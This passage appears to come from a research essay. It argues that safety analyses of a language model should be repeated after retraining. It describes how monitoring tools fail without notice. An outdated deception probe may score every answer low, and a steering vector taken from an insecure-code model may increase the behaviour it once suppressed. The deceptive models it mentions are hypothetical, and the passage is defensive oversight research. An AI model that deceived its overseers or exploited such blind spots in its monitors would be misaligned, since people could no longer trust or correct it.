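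The argument for repeating the safety analysis after retraining is that wrongly relying on old findings could do serious harm. A serious fault may affect only a few prompts or a few seeds, so similar average scores are weak evidence that the new model is safe. Tools can also fail unnoticed. A steering vector may increase the behaviour it used to suppress, as the direction from the insecure-code model did. An outdated deception probe may give every answer a low score, just as a working probe would if the model were honest. Testing a new model also usually costs far less than training it.

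If an earlier model had a fault, developers have good reason to check a new model for it, and the methods they used on the old model are a good place to start. But a pass on the old model is a poor reason to skip the check, especially after a retrain from scratch. Before reusing a deception probe, for example, developers can test it on honest and deceptive answers from the new model, with a passing score set in advance, and refit it if it falls short. They can only do this for kinds of deception they already know how to produce.
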